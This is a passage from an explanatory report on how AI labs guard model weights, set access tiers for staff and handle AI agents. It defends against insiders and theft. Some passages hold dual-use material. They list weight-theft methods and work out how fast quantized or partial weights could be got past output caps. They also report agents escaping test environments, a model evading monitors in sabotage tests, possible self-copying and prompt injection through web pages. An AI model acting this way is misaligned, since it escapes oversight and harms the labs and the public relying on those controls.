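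FLIR also shows what happens when the *identity records* aren't connected to the computers. A lab's personnel department knows who someone is, which team she is on and when her contract ends. The cluster may record only that a program under the account "training-team" read a file. If 40 people can start programs under that account, the lab can't tell from the log which of them did it, and it can't remove one person's access without changing the account for all of them. Each program should therefore carry the name of the person who started it.

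AI assistants make this separation more urgent. Suppose a lab gives its staff an assistant that answers questions by searching all internal documents and chats. If it searches with its own broad permissions, a contractor who can't open a report on a new training method could still get a summary of it, perhaps without knowing the report exists. The assistant should search only what the person asking could open herself. This is harder to ensure when the assistant passes part of the job to another program, because each program has to pass on who made the original request.

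*Mixed deliveries* like the Air Force One package could also happen at a lab. An engineer who wants outside testers to run an evaluation might send them a copy of her whole project folder. Besides the test program they need, the folder might contain a settings file that describes how the lab built the model, or even a checkpoint she forgot about. She could search the folder for things to remove, but anything she missed would go to the testers. It is safer to start with an empty package and add only what the testers need, because if she forgets a file, the tests won't run and the testers will ask for it.

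*People who move* between teams may keep their old permissions. A researcher who spends a year each on training, safety testing and a product may end up able to open all three teams' files, unless someone removes her from the first two. The longest-serving staff will then often have the widest access, whether or not their jobs require it. Contractors are harder to track because another company employs them and may not tell the lab when they leave or change jobs. Boeing's experience in Australia suggests that a lab shouldn't wait to be told. It can make every contractor's access expire after, say, 60 days unless a manager renews it. Managers will be tempted to renew everything on the list without reading it, so the lab should keep each list short and ask what the person is working on.

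A cloud host is roughly like one of Boeing's partner sites, except that it may hold the lab's most valuable file. The host's administrators maintain the machines that store the weights, but they don't appear in the lab's personnel records. The lab can require the host to name the people who may work on those machines and to report changes. But the lab will still be relying on someone else's records, as Boeing did with its staffing firms, so it also needs technical protection for the weights that doesn't depend on the host's staff behaving well.

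Labs are probably most exposed to a senior person in a hurry, as at Microwave Engineering. Suppose a training run is failing and the head of research tells an administrator to give an outside specialist access until Friday. The administrator knows the specialist hasn't been vetted, but she also knows that the head of research decides on promotions. A rule in a control plan won't help her much unless she can say no without damaging her career, so she should report to someone outside research. If she does say yes, the system should at least close the access automatically on Friday, since by then everyone will be thinking about the next problem. Intevac kept its engineer's access open for months after finding the mistake.

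Separation works least well for chat. A program can stop someone from attaching a restricted file to a message, much as an email system could have stopped the second Air Force One leak. It can't reliably stop a researcher from typing "we got the gain by doing the second stage first" in a channel with 600 members, and that sentence may be worth more to a competitor than the attachment. Smaller channels for each project would limit how many people see the message, but they would also hide it from a colleague on another team who is stuck on the same problem. A lab therefore has to decide which few methods are important enough to restrict despite that loss.

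## Protecting the weights themselves

A model's weights can number a trillion, far too many to type out, whereas a researcher can reveal a training method in one chat message. Most of a lab's staff also have no reason to read the weights, since they can use a model without access to the file that stores them. By contrast, a machinist can't cut a turbine blade from a technical drawing without seeing its dimensions.

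The size of the weights is the best argument that an internal firewall can protect them better than it has protected drawings. It is also part of why RAND (2024), which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, concentrated on weights. RAND contrasts them with a model's architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fill in. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and any of them can leave with it in their head, but the weights are far too big to memorize.

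A lab gets this advantage only if it stops people from holding copies they don't need. In a May 2025 conference talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the labs on the top level of RAND's scale.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a lab's weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code on the lab's computers, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that checks passwords, and getting around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the file. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distilling a model through its answers. The other four are eavesdropping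 and getting into isolated networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribing employees, threatening their families, or training an agent to apply for a job.

RAND also sorts attackers into five groups by their resources. Each security level is the protection a lab needs against the matching group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks about insiders |
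|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Nothing aimed at deliberate theft by staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at this level |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks for everyone, screening every six months for people with access to weights, and outside testers who attack with an employee's login |
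| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | A reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons staff, and occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and people with sensitive access get bodyguards and counterintelligence support |

A lab could follow all of RAND's recommendations for SL2 and still have no defence designed to stop its own engineers. RAND groups employees with outside criminals at SL3 because stopping either takes a similar investment and many of the same measures work against both.

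RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should protect the weights even if all the others have failed. The extra layers are there because a capable attacker may know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

The levels come from expert judgement, and RAND didn't test them against real attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best guesses about what would work.

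### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, a lab keeps weights only on servers and regularly searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, staff can't make copies on their own, even for debugging. The lab keeps a few copies in central stores on dedicated machines, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Anyone who wants another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

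RAND also suggests limits on how many people may do each kind of work with the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on them if the system restricts the output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought that reduction was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the cost.

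Part of this disagreement disappears if "access" means being able to copy the file. A lab rarely needs to set up a new full copy, and 20 people are enough to do it. The hard part is letting hundreds of researchers run experiments without giving them a way to take the file.

### Using the weights without reading them

RAND proposes making everyone use the weights through a narrow interface. One kind allows only functions that the security team has checked. For example, a customer-facing service takes in text and sends back text. A researcher who wants to train the model further can send numbers in, get results from its final layer and send corrections back, all without seeing the weights. Checking the functions is difficult because even one that returns a single weight by its position could let someone copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

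Another option is to let researchers run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data they can take out. RAND suggests that the yearly total might be less than 1 percent of the size of the weights, and gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, for no more than 50 accounts. One person who used the whole quota for theft would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model, but 50 accounts used together could remove it in 20 months. That is 60 percent a year, far above RAND's 1 percent, so a lab that gives each researcher a quota also needs a cap on the total.

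For work that fits neither of these, the lab can provide an isolated room where the computers have no outside network connection and no working USB ports. Nobody may bring storage devices in or out. Researchers can do whatever they want with the weights there, but they can leave with only what they remember or write down.

### A second person's approval

Some people will still need to handle the file itself, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls their access. An employee who needs access to weights must plug in a physical security key, give a reason and have a second person approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker with an employee's password would also need that employee's key and would have to persuade a colleague that the request made sense.

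RAND applies the same two-person approval rule to every change to the software that guards the weights. The lab also has to remove shortcuts, such as an option to force a change through. At SL4, each change must also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect. Without the delay, someone who had taken over two engineers' laptops could propose a malicious change from one, approve it from the other, and have it take effect while both engineers were asleep.

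To illustrate how the number of authorized people and the second approval work together, assume that each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an attacker bribes or threatens them or takes over their account. This rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of *n* people is compromised in a year is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

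| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

If a thief needs only one compromised person, a lab with 1,000 authorized people will probably have one within a year. Requiring two people cuts the risk only from 63 to 26 percent, because a group that large will often contain two compromised people. With 50 authorized people, the same requirement cuts the risk by a factor of about 40.

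The weakest part is the assumption that accounts are compromised independently. A single flaw in the software on every laptop could let a hacker into dozens of accounts in one night, so getting two would be hardly more difficult than getting one. Each person's risk would also rise, because an intelligence agency that learns that only 50 people can open the file will concentrate on them. If this raised each person's risk tenfold, to 1 percent, the chance of at least one compromise would be 39 percent and of at least two would be 9 percent.

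The second approver can also be honest but careless. If approvers approve one fraudulent request in ten, then in a group of 50 the yearly risk from a single compromised person with a careless colleague is about 0.5 percent, four times the risk from two compromised people. So a lab should probably worry more about approvers who click "yes" without reading than about conspiracies. The calculation also overstates the risk from two compromised people, since they may work for different spies or be unable to approve each other's requests.

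### How long the file takes to leave

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out of the organization's network. Anthropic limits how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and considers this its most unusual control because it makes the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. The company called its first version preliminary and expects eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed.

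A 2-terabyte weight file, again as an illustration, contains 16 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second would transfer it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the lab limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, which is 125 times slower, the transfer takes about 23 days. That gives the security team three weeks to notice it, provided they are monitoring for it. At RAND's limit of 1 percent a year, transferring the whole file would take 100 years.

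A data transfer limit set in software fails if the attacker controls the software. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the limit built into the hardware, for example by using cables that can't carry data faster than the limit allows. The limit covers all connections combined and allows a total of about 5 percent of the weights to be transferred per year.

The calculation assumes that the thief needs the whole file. RAND warns that models often work reasonably well with each weight rounded to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only 500 gigabytes, which takes about six days to transfer at 1 megabyte per second. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", networks that use only some of their parts for each request, and a quarter of such a model might be enough to be dangerous. Transferring a quarter of the 4-bit version would take about 35 hours. RAND recommends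 assuming that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

The limits also suit some systems much better than others. A research cluster can often limit its output to short summaries. But a service that sends text to a million customers at once, at 400 bytes per second each, sends out as much data as the whole 2-terabyte file every 83 minutes. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would be too high to protect the weights, so the lab has to rely on an interface that can send only the model's answers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from the task force, accept that a cap works only where the weights are much larger than the output people need.

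This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it would be an extremely useful defence and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Either group could be right, depending on whether it had a research cluster or a public service in mind. Limiting output wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive in either setting.

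### Encryption while the model runs

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip can't do arithmetic with encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the system decrypts them whenever the model runs. An administrator of the machine or a malicious program may then be able to read them from memory. This matters particularly when a cloud company runs the machines.

*Confidential computing* is a way to close that gap. The chip has a sealed area that creates its own decryption key and never reveals it. The weights enter this area encrypted, and the chip decrypts them there, runs only programs the lab has checked and signed, and outputs only the model's answer. Even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to look inside. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips.

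Two years later there were still gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, for example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. Chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Someone who controls the machine might also misuse approved programs by running a long sequence of operations that together leak the weights, even if each reveals nothing by itself. One proposed defence is for the chip to accept only approved sequences.

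A lab can't fix most of this alone. The features have to be designed into the chip, which takes years, so the lab needs to ask for them long before buying.

### Isolated buildings and the people in them

For SL5, RAND recommends that a lab keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except when it uses them to serve customers. Several people would have to approve anything that leaves the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave in a month. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach this level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

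Thiergart and colleagues are trying to turn the idea into specifications for buildings, equipment and jobs. Their first draft, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It is planning for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

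In this design, the lab develops the protected models entirely on an isolated network, which can connect several sites through encrypted links. The network contains *weight enclaves*, the only places where people or programs can work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send at that speed has to travel on an encrypted drive.

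The rooms follow US government standards for handling secret intelligence. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, and pairs of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind another person. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a well-equipped spy nearby can extract information.

The draft also assigns every job at the lab one of five sensitivity levels. The lab would rescreen people at the lowest level every 18 months and people at the highest every 13 months. Employees at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and above would also have to report their travel. People at the top level, the *custodians*, would also accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

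Only custodians could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. At least one custodian would have to join every two-person authorization involving the weights. An executive who wanted to show the system to a friend, as Microwave Engineering's president shared data with his scientist, would need a custodian to come along, which helps only if the custodian is willing to refuse him.

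Thiergart and colleagues rely heavily on these two-person rules because they doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a major state. Their draft allows a lab's own security chief to certify the rooms, but they leave open whether this would give much less assurance than a government inspection.

The draft does little to address AI systems as insiders. It is mainly for a lab that has almost fully automated its research, where models would write and run many of the experiments. The draft keeps those experiments outside the enclaves and acknowledges that a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but it leaves measures aimed specifically at that threat to a later version. A limit of 50 people with access gives less protection if each of them directs 20 AI agents with the same permissions.

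### What labs say they have built

Anthropic introduced its "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3, protections in May 2025 with the release of its Claude Opus 4 model. Besides two-person authorization and limits on outgoing data, it reported more than 100 new security controls, including one that blocks unapproved programs from running on staff computers. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. Outside companies that host the models must have equivalent controls, including approval before anyone deploys a model, code review by several people, and protection against insiders.

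The standard leaves out the insiders who could do the most damage. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it temporarily, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope, even an ordinary engineer with a grudge. According to Anthropic's record of changes (2023), the company's policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion in the same month that it introduced the protections.

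RAND's SL3, by comparison, should stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic's engineer is still subject to the two-person rule, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against people like her. But Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them, so its "level 3" offers less assurance than RAND's against the main threat an internal firewall is meant to stop.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and now publishes its detailed goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since July, keeps this arrangement. In the roadmap as of May 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3 for its most powerful models. It aimed to have centralized records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

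The company had also started a more ambitious project, a mock version of a secure research environment, but postponed the first phase from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on the general improvements. A year earlier, it had written that it might eventually have to move its weights onto isolated networks, but early discussions left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years.

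The SL5 timetable is a serious problem because the models that most need the isolated network could exist for a year or two before the network does, even if the task force finishes on schedule in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, and the task force is designing SL5 for that situation.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Vijay Bolina, who formerly held that role at Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft, as did several people from Anthropic. Their involvement suggests that the leading labs take the idea seriously, but it doesn't commit any of them to building it. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

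### The cost to research speed

Many researchers' everyday tools would not work under these rules. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of RAND's SL3 interfaces.

Even without the weights, such research produces a lot of data. A model with 100 layers might produce 10,000 numbers per layer for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. At 2 bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes per token. A researcher who took those numbers back to her desk would use up RAND's monthly gigabyte on a single page of text. She could instead analyse them inside the secure system and take out a one-page chart, as the SL5 draft recommends. That works well when she knows what she is looking for but poorly for browsing.

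The enclaves would slow her down more. She couldn't write code interactively in them, because the lab would have to test and sign each program first. If she normally tries 30 small changes a day and each one took an hour to approve, she would get through about eight. She could do some of the work on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave, if that model has the fault she is trying to fix.

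Enclaves could also hamper training. Labs may spread a large training run across several data centres, which constantly exchange updates to the weights. Enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection, so staff might have to carry the updates between them on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training across sites infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

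In the 2025 talk, Thiergart warned against simply copying government practice. Splitting a lab into strict compartments would have "prohibitive productivity costs", official security clearances take too long, and engineers don't want to move to remote data centres in the desert. A lab that adopted all these practices while its rivals didn't would fall behind, and might then have less valuable weights to protect.

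The least disruptive controls are also among the most useful. Keeping weights off laptops, letting only 20 people make full copies and requiring a second approval would affect most researchers very little, because few of them need to store weights on a laptop or make full copies. A lab has much less excuse for delaying these steps than for delaying an isolated network.

Thiergart also left open whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users. The later draft allows people on the isolated network to use them but does not provide for a public website. A lab would probably reserve SL5 for models it uses only internally, and protect a model less strictly once it started selling access. By then it would have to be confident that the risk of losing those weights was acceptable.

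## Setting tiers of access to powerful models

An employee can use a dangerous capability without access to the weights. Suppose an engineer with an ordinary staff account gets an unreleased model to find a flaw in a hospital's login software and write a program that exploits it. She now has a working attack in a few kilobytes of text, and no alarm has gone off because the weights never moved. Limits on copying the weights don't prevent this, so a lab also needs rules on who may use each model and for what.

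### Why some versions are more sensitive than others

A lab usually trains its model to refuse some requests and runs separate programs that screen what people ask. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of both protections on requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login check. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with the screening programs running and 2 percent without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95 percent.

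The Cyber model wasn't much more skilled than Sol. On one hard test of turning a known flaw into a full attack, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 turns, and OpenAI put both models in the same risk category. Most of the gap between them therefore seems to come from how often they refuse requests. A lab that restricted models by skill alone would treat these two the same, although one answers nearly everything the other refuses.

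Some employees need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. A biologist testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen learns little from refusals, because the model may refuse whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Cyber evaluators have the same problem. Product engineers need early access to a new model to build tools around it, but they can normally use it with the safeguards that customers will get. An early model may not have those safeguards yet, which is one reason to keep the first group of users small.

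The tests can also produce dangerous material. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company tested its Astra model on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Until Chrome's developers fix such flaws, anyone who can read the test transcript could use it to begin building an attack on Chrome users.

### When an answer is controlled information

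According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the ITAR define technical data by its purpose, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, tested whether public models from four leading US developers would produce such data, with help from a specialist who used to classify military items for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions without jailbreaks. They didn't build anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't show how reliable the information is.

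Export law exempts public information, but that exemption doesn't necessarily cover a model's answers, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a reply to one person isn't a publication. The second reason is easier to apply, because the first requires someone to search for earlier publications of the same instructions, which may take longer than writing them did.

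If a model's answer is export-controlled, the lab is probably the exporter, since it runs the model and decides who may use it. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so the lab could be liable even for an answer that a user tricked the model into giving. Releasing the answer to a foreign employee inside the lab could count as a deemed export.

The counter-argument comes from three older opinions on cloud computing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2009) decided that a company renting out computing power isn't exporting anything, isn't the exporter of whatever results its customers produce, and needn't ask their nationality. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*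 (2026). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software when people use a program on a remote server without downloading it. By this reasoning, a foreign employee who questions a model receives no software, and the answers are her own results.

That reasoning works for access to the model but less well for the model's answers. The cloud customers of 2009 supplied their own data, and the provider couldn't see what they ran, whereas an employee who asks a model how to shape a radar antenna receives know-how that she didn't supply. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". Export Law Blog had already found the 2009 reasoning slightly inconsistent with the usual rule that giving foreign nationals access to technical data is an export. The opinions also interpret only the EAR, so they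 offer no protection under the ITAR.

The Remote Access Security Act could change the position on software. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and in March it still needed action by a Senate committee. The bill covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. A British engineer in San Francisco who uses a model on servers in Texas would fit that wording. However, BIS would still have to write the rules, and the Commerce Secretary would have to find that such use could pose a serious risk.

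For now, the most plausible reading is that using a model doesn't count as exporting software, but an individual answer can still count as an export of technology. A lab can't find those answers in a log of opened files, because the employee may have received them without opening a file.

### Keeping a record of what people ask

Just Security recommends that labs log employees' interactions with internal models as part of a technology control plan. To be useful, each entry needs the employee's name, the model version, which safeguards were on, and the full text of the request and answer. An expert can need hours to decide whether one answer is controlled, so the lab can't classify answers before showing them. But it can keep the text and work out later who received what.

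Logging carries a legal risk. BIS noted in 2009 that a provider needs a licence for a service that it knows will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability of this as knowledge. A lab that stores every conversation may find it harder to say that it didn't know. But a lab without records can't show that a suspicious employee received only harmless answers, and FLIR's experience suggests that regulators won't assume the answers were harmless.

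If 2,000 employees each use 5 million tokens a day, including those used by their software, the total is 10 billion tokens, or roughly 40 gigabytes of text. That much text is cheap to store, but nobody could read it all, so other programs have to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that use little computing power check every token a model produces and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough detectors. The company estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

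Those detectors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which are mostly forms of misbehaviour by the model. An employee who patiently asks a willing model for advice on growing a pathogen might trigger none of them. A lab therefore also has to monitor what people ask for and check whether it fits their work.

The log is dangerous too, since it collects the model's most dangerous answers in one place. Employees should be able to read a logged answer only if their access tier would have let them get it from the model themselves. Employees will dislike having their questions stored, and some may turn to outside tools that the lab can't monitor. The lab can reduce that risk by telling them who reads the log and why, and by not using it to judge their performance.

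### Tiers that labs already use

Labs have published more about tiers for customers than about tiers for their own staff. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for public release. Under Project Glasswing, it let the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies test the model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI and Google also reserve the versions of their models that are most capable at hacking for vetted users, according to analysts at Futurum Group. The government can also influence who gets access. In June, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a smaller group of approved organizations.

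OpenAI has published detailed rules for its program, Daybreak. Any customer can use the general models with standard safeguards. Approved defenders in the "Blue" tier get fewer refusals from several of those models for work such as analysing malware. Approved organizations in the "Red" tier can also use specialized models to attack systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates an earlier version of these tiers with a published software flaw. At the lowest tier, the model refused to write a program to exploit the flaw. At the middle tier, it wrote the program but refused to try it on a live target. At the top tier, it ran the attack and took over a test server.

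Several of the current rules, which OpenAI sets out on its help pages, would suit a lab's own employees.

- **Approval alone changes nothing.** An administrator has to enable Daybreak for a particular role or project. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then has to switch it on.
- **The default is the lowest tier.** With earlier models, a program that didn't specify a tier got the highest one its owner had. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards.
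- **A new model needs new approval.** Organizations in the Red tier can't use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced in November 2026, until the company approves them for that model separately.
- **Old users have to qualify again.** Individuals must use a physical security key, and those who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to set one up or lose it.

OpenAI has released models internally in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, many projects were still waiting to move to more isolated computers, and safety research had priority. By the time OpenAI released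 Astra in September, it also had a test of whether a model behaves as intended, which can block even internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

These stages apply to projects rather than to individual employees. A project could continue if its computers were secure enough, but OpenAI hasn't announced which employees could use Astra or how it vetted them. It may have such rules and keep them private to avoid helping spies. Still, it would be strange for a lab to require a physical key and an approved project from an outside security tester but require less from an employee who uses a model with fewer safeguards.

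### Four tiers in a lab of 2,000 people

The following scheme is for a hypothetical lab. Each employee belongs to one tier, and each tier includes all the permissions of the tiers below it. No tier grants permission to copy weights.

| Tier | People | What they may do | Vetting | Logging | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | Use released models with normal safeguards | Identity, immigration status and restricted-party lists | The lab keeps all text for 90 days and programs scan it | When the person leaves |
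| 2 | 600 | Use unreleased models with safeguards on | Also questions about outside work and foreign contacts | The lab keeps all text for a year and programs scan it | After six months or a change of team |
| 3 | 80 | Use versions with safeguards loosened in one subject, on an isolated network | Also a review of finances and an export check for that subject | The lab keeps all text for five years, and specialists read what the programs flag and a random sample | After 30 days or when the test ends |
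| 4 | 20 | Remove safeguards, and use versions that have none | As close to a government clearance as the lab can manage | As for tier 3, and a second person approves each session | After eight hours |

Suppose a biologist joins the lab to test a new model and starts in tier 2. Her manager requests tier 3 access for biology, naming the test and its end date, and someone outside the team approves it. The ITAR cover technical data on some biological agents, and Lawfare warns that even informal discussions with foreign nationals about how a model could help weaponize anthrax create difficulties for evaluators. The lab therefore checks the citizenship or immigration status of the biologist and everyone who will see her results.

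For the next month the model answers her biology questions but still refuses to write malware. Her transcripts stay on the isolated network. She takes out only the scores and a summary that a colleague has checked. On day 31 her account automatically drops back to tier 2. If she hasn't finished, her manager has to apply again.

Sampling in tiers 3 and 4 can easily miss a few improper requests. If those 100 people make 50 requests each per day, the specialists face 5,000 requests. One reader could manage a random 250 of them, or one in 20. If someone slipped in ten improper requests, the reader would have a 60 percent chance of seeing none of them, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Reading all 5,000 at one a minute would take 83 hours of work each day, so the scanning programs must catch most improper requests. The vetting and the narrow subjects also matter because a careful insider will phrase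 all ten requests to get past those programs.

Tier 2 will cause the most arguments, because nearly every engineer wants the newest model. The lab could have most of them wait until the model has passed its tests and then move it down to tier 1, which is much less work than vetting another 500 people.

### How tiers go wrong

Access tends to accumulate, as it did in the export cases. Suppose that 20 people a month enter tier 3 and that each needs access for four months. If access ends when the need does, the tier stays at 80 people. If nobody is removed, it grows from 80 to 560 in two years, which is more than a quarter of the company. Each of them once had a good reason for access, so a manager who reviews the list name by name may find nothing to object to. The lab should compare the size of the tier with the amount of testing under way.

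However, a developer doesn't have to loosen its tiers on schedule. In September, OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to Blue customers later, but late in the year its rules still reserved them for Red customers. The rules are also looser for older models than for new ones. Blue customers get fewer refusals with GPT-6 Sol but not with GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer who stays in the same tier doesn't automatically gain more power with each release.

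Exceptions are harder to remove. OpenAI doesn't accept applications from individuals for the Red tier, but some individuals have access as an exception, with no stated end date. It has handled GPT-5.5-Cyber better. Only existing customers may keep using that model, and on 1 February 2027 OpenAI will withdraw it from its service for programmers. Retiring a model ends every exception attached to it, including forgotten ones. A lab can do the same for staff by setting an end date when it grants each exception. If 30 people need the same exception, the tier's boundary is probably wrong.

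When people share an account, a lab can't tell from its logs which of them sent a request or opened a file. Programs usually reach a model with a key, a long password that identifies a project but not a person, so the lab should reject any request that doesn't also include a person's name.

Access keys cannot stop people from running requests for colleagues who lack access. An engineer in tier 1 might ask a friend in tier 3 to run a prompt and paste the answer into a chat. The request would look legitimate in the log because the friend is authorized to use the model. To make this harder, the system can label each answer with the tier of the model that wrote it and block labelled text from leaving the isolated network. Testers should also have to link each session to a test, so that a request about hospital software stands out during a biology evaluation.

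### AI agents as holders of access

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by running programs, opening files and sending messages. It often uses the login of the employee who started it, so other systems treat it as that employee. During the biologist's month in tier 3, an agent that she asks to tidy her spreadsheets can also query the loosened model. It might then put the answers in a shared document because they seem relevant, which she would know not to do.

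Several labs have reported agents escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of a break-in by its agents only a week later. An outsider might also hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and use an employee's access without stealing her password.

Agents therefore need their own identities and their own tier. In the invented lab, an agent would start with tier 1 access even if its owner is in tier 3. The owner could give it additional permissions for a particular task, but only ones she has herself, and these would expire when the task ends. The log would record both the agent and its owner. An agent that starts other agents could give them only permissions it already has.

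Two of the lab's rules need changing for agents. Tier 4 requires a second person's approval, and an agent must not count as that person. Otherwise, an employee could have her own agent approve her request. A 30-day limit on permission also does little to restrict an agent. A tester who makes 50 requests a day makes 1,500 in that time, while an agent that makes one every ten seconds makes about 259,000. An agent's permission should therefore include a maximum number of requests as well as an end date.

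An agent that serves a whole team can also show people answers above their tier. If a tier 3 tester asks it a question in a chat channel with five tier 1 colleagues, the colleagues will see the answer too. The agent should use the lowest tier of anyone in the channel, and send the tester to a private session for anything more.

Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring a person because an agent often writes out its reasoning as it works. This reasoning is useful evidence, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tests when testers told it to. The lab should therefore also record the agent's actions in a system that the agent can't change. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to also use a separate program that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

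All this makes agents slower, because they will stop to ask for permission. Busy engineers will approve requests without reading them or hand over their own logins. If 600 engineers in tier 2 each run five agents, the lab has 3,000 agents, more than it has employees and too many for administrators to set up by hand. An engineer should be able to create a properly limited agent login in a few seconds, so that doing so is easier than sharing her own.

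## Deliberate theft and knowledge that leaves with people

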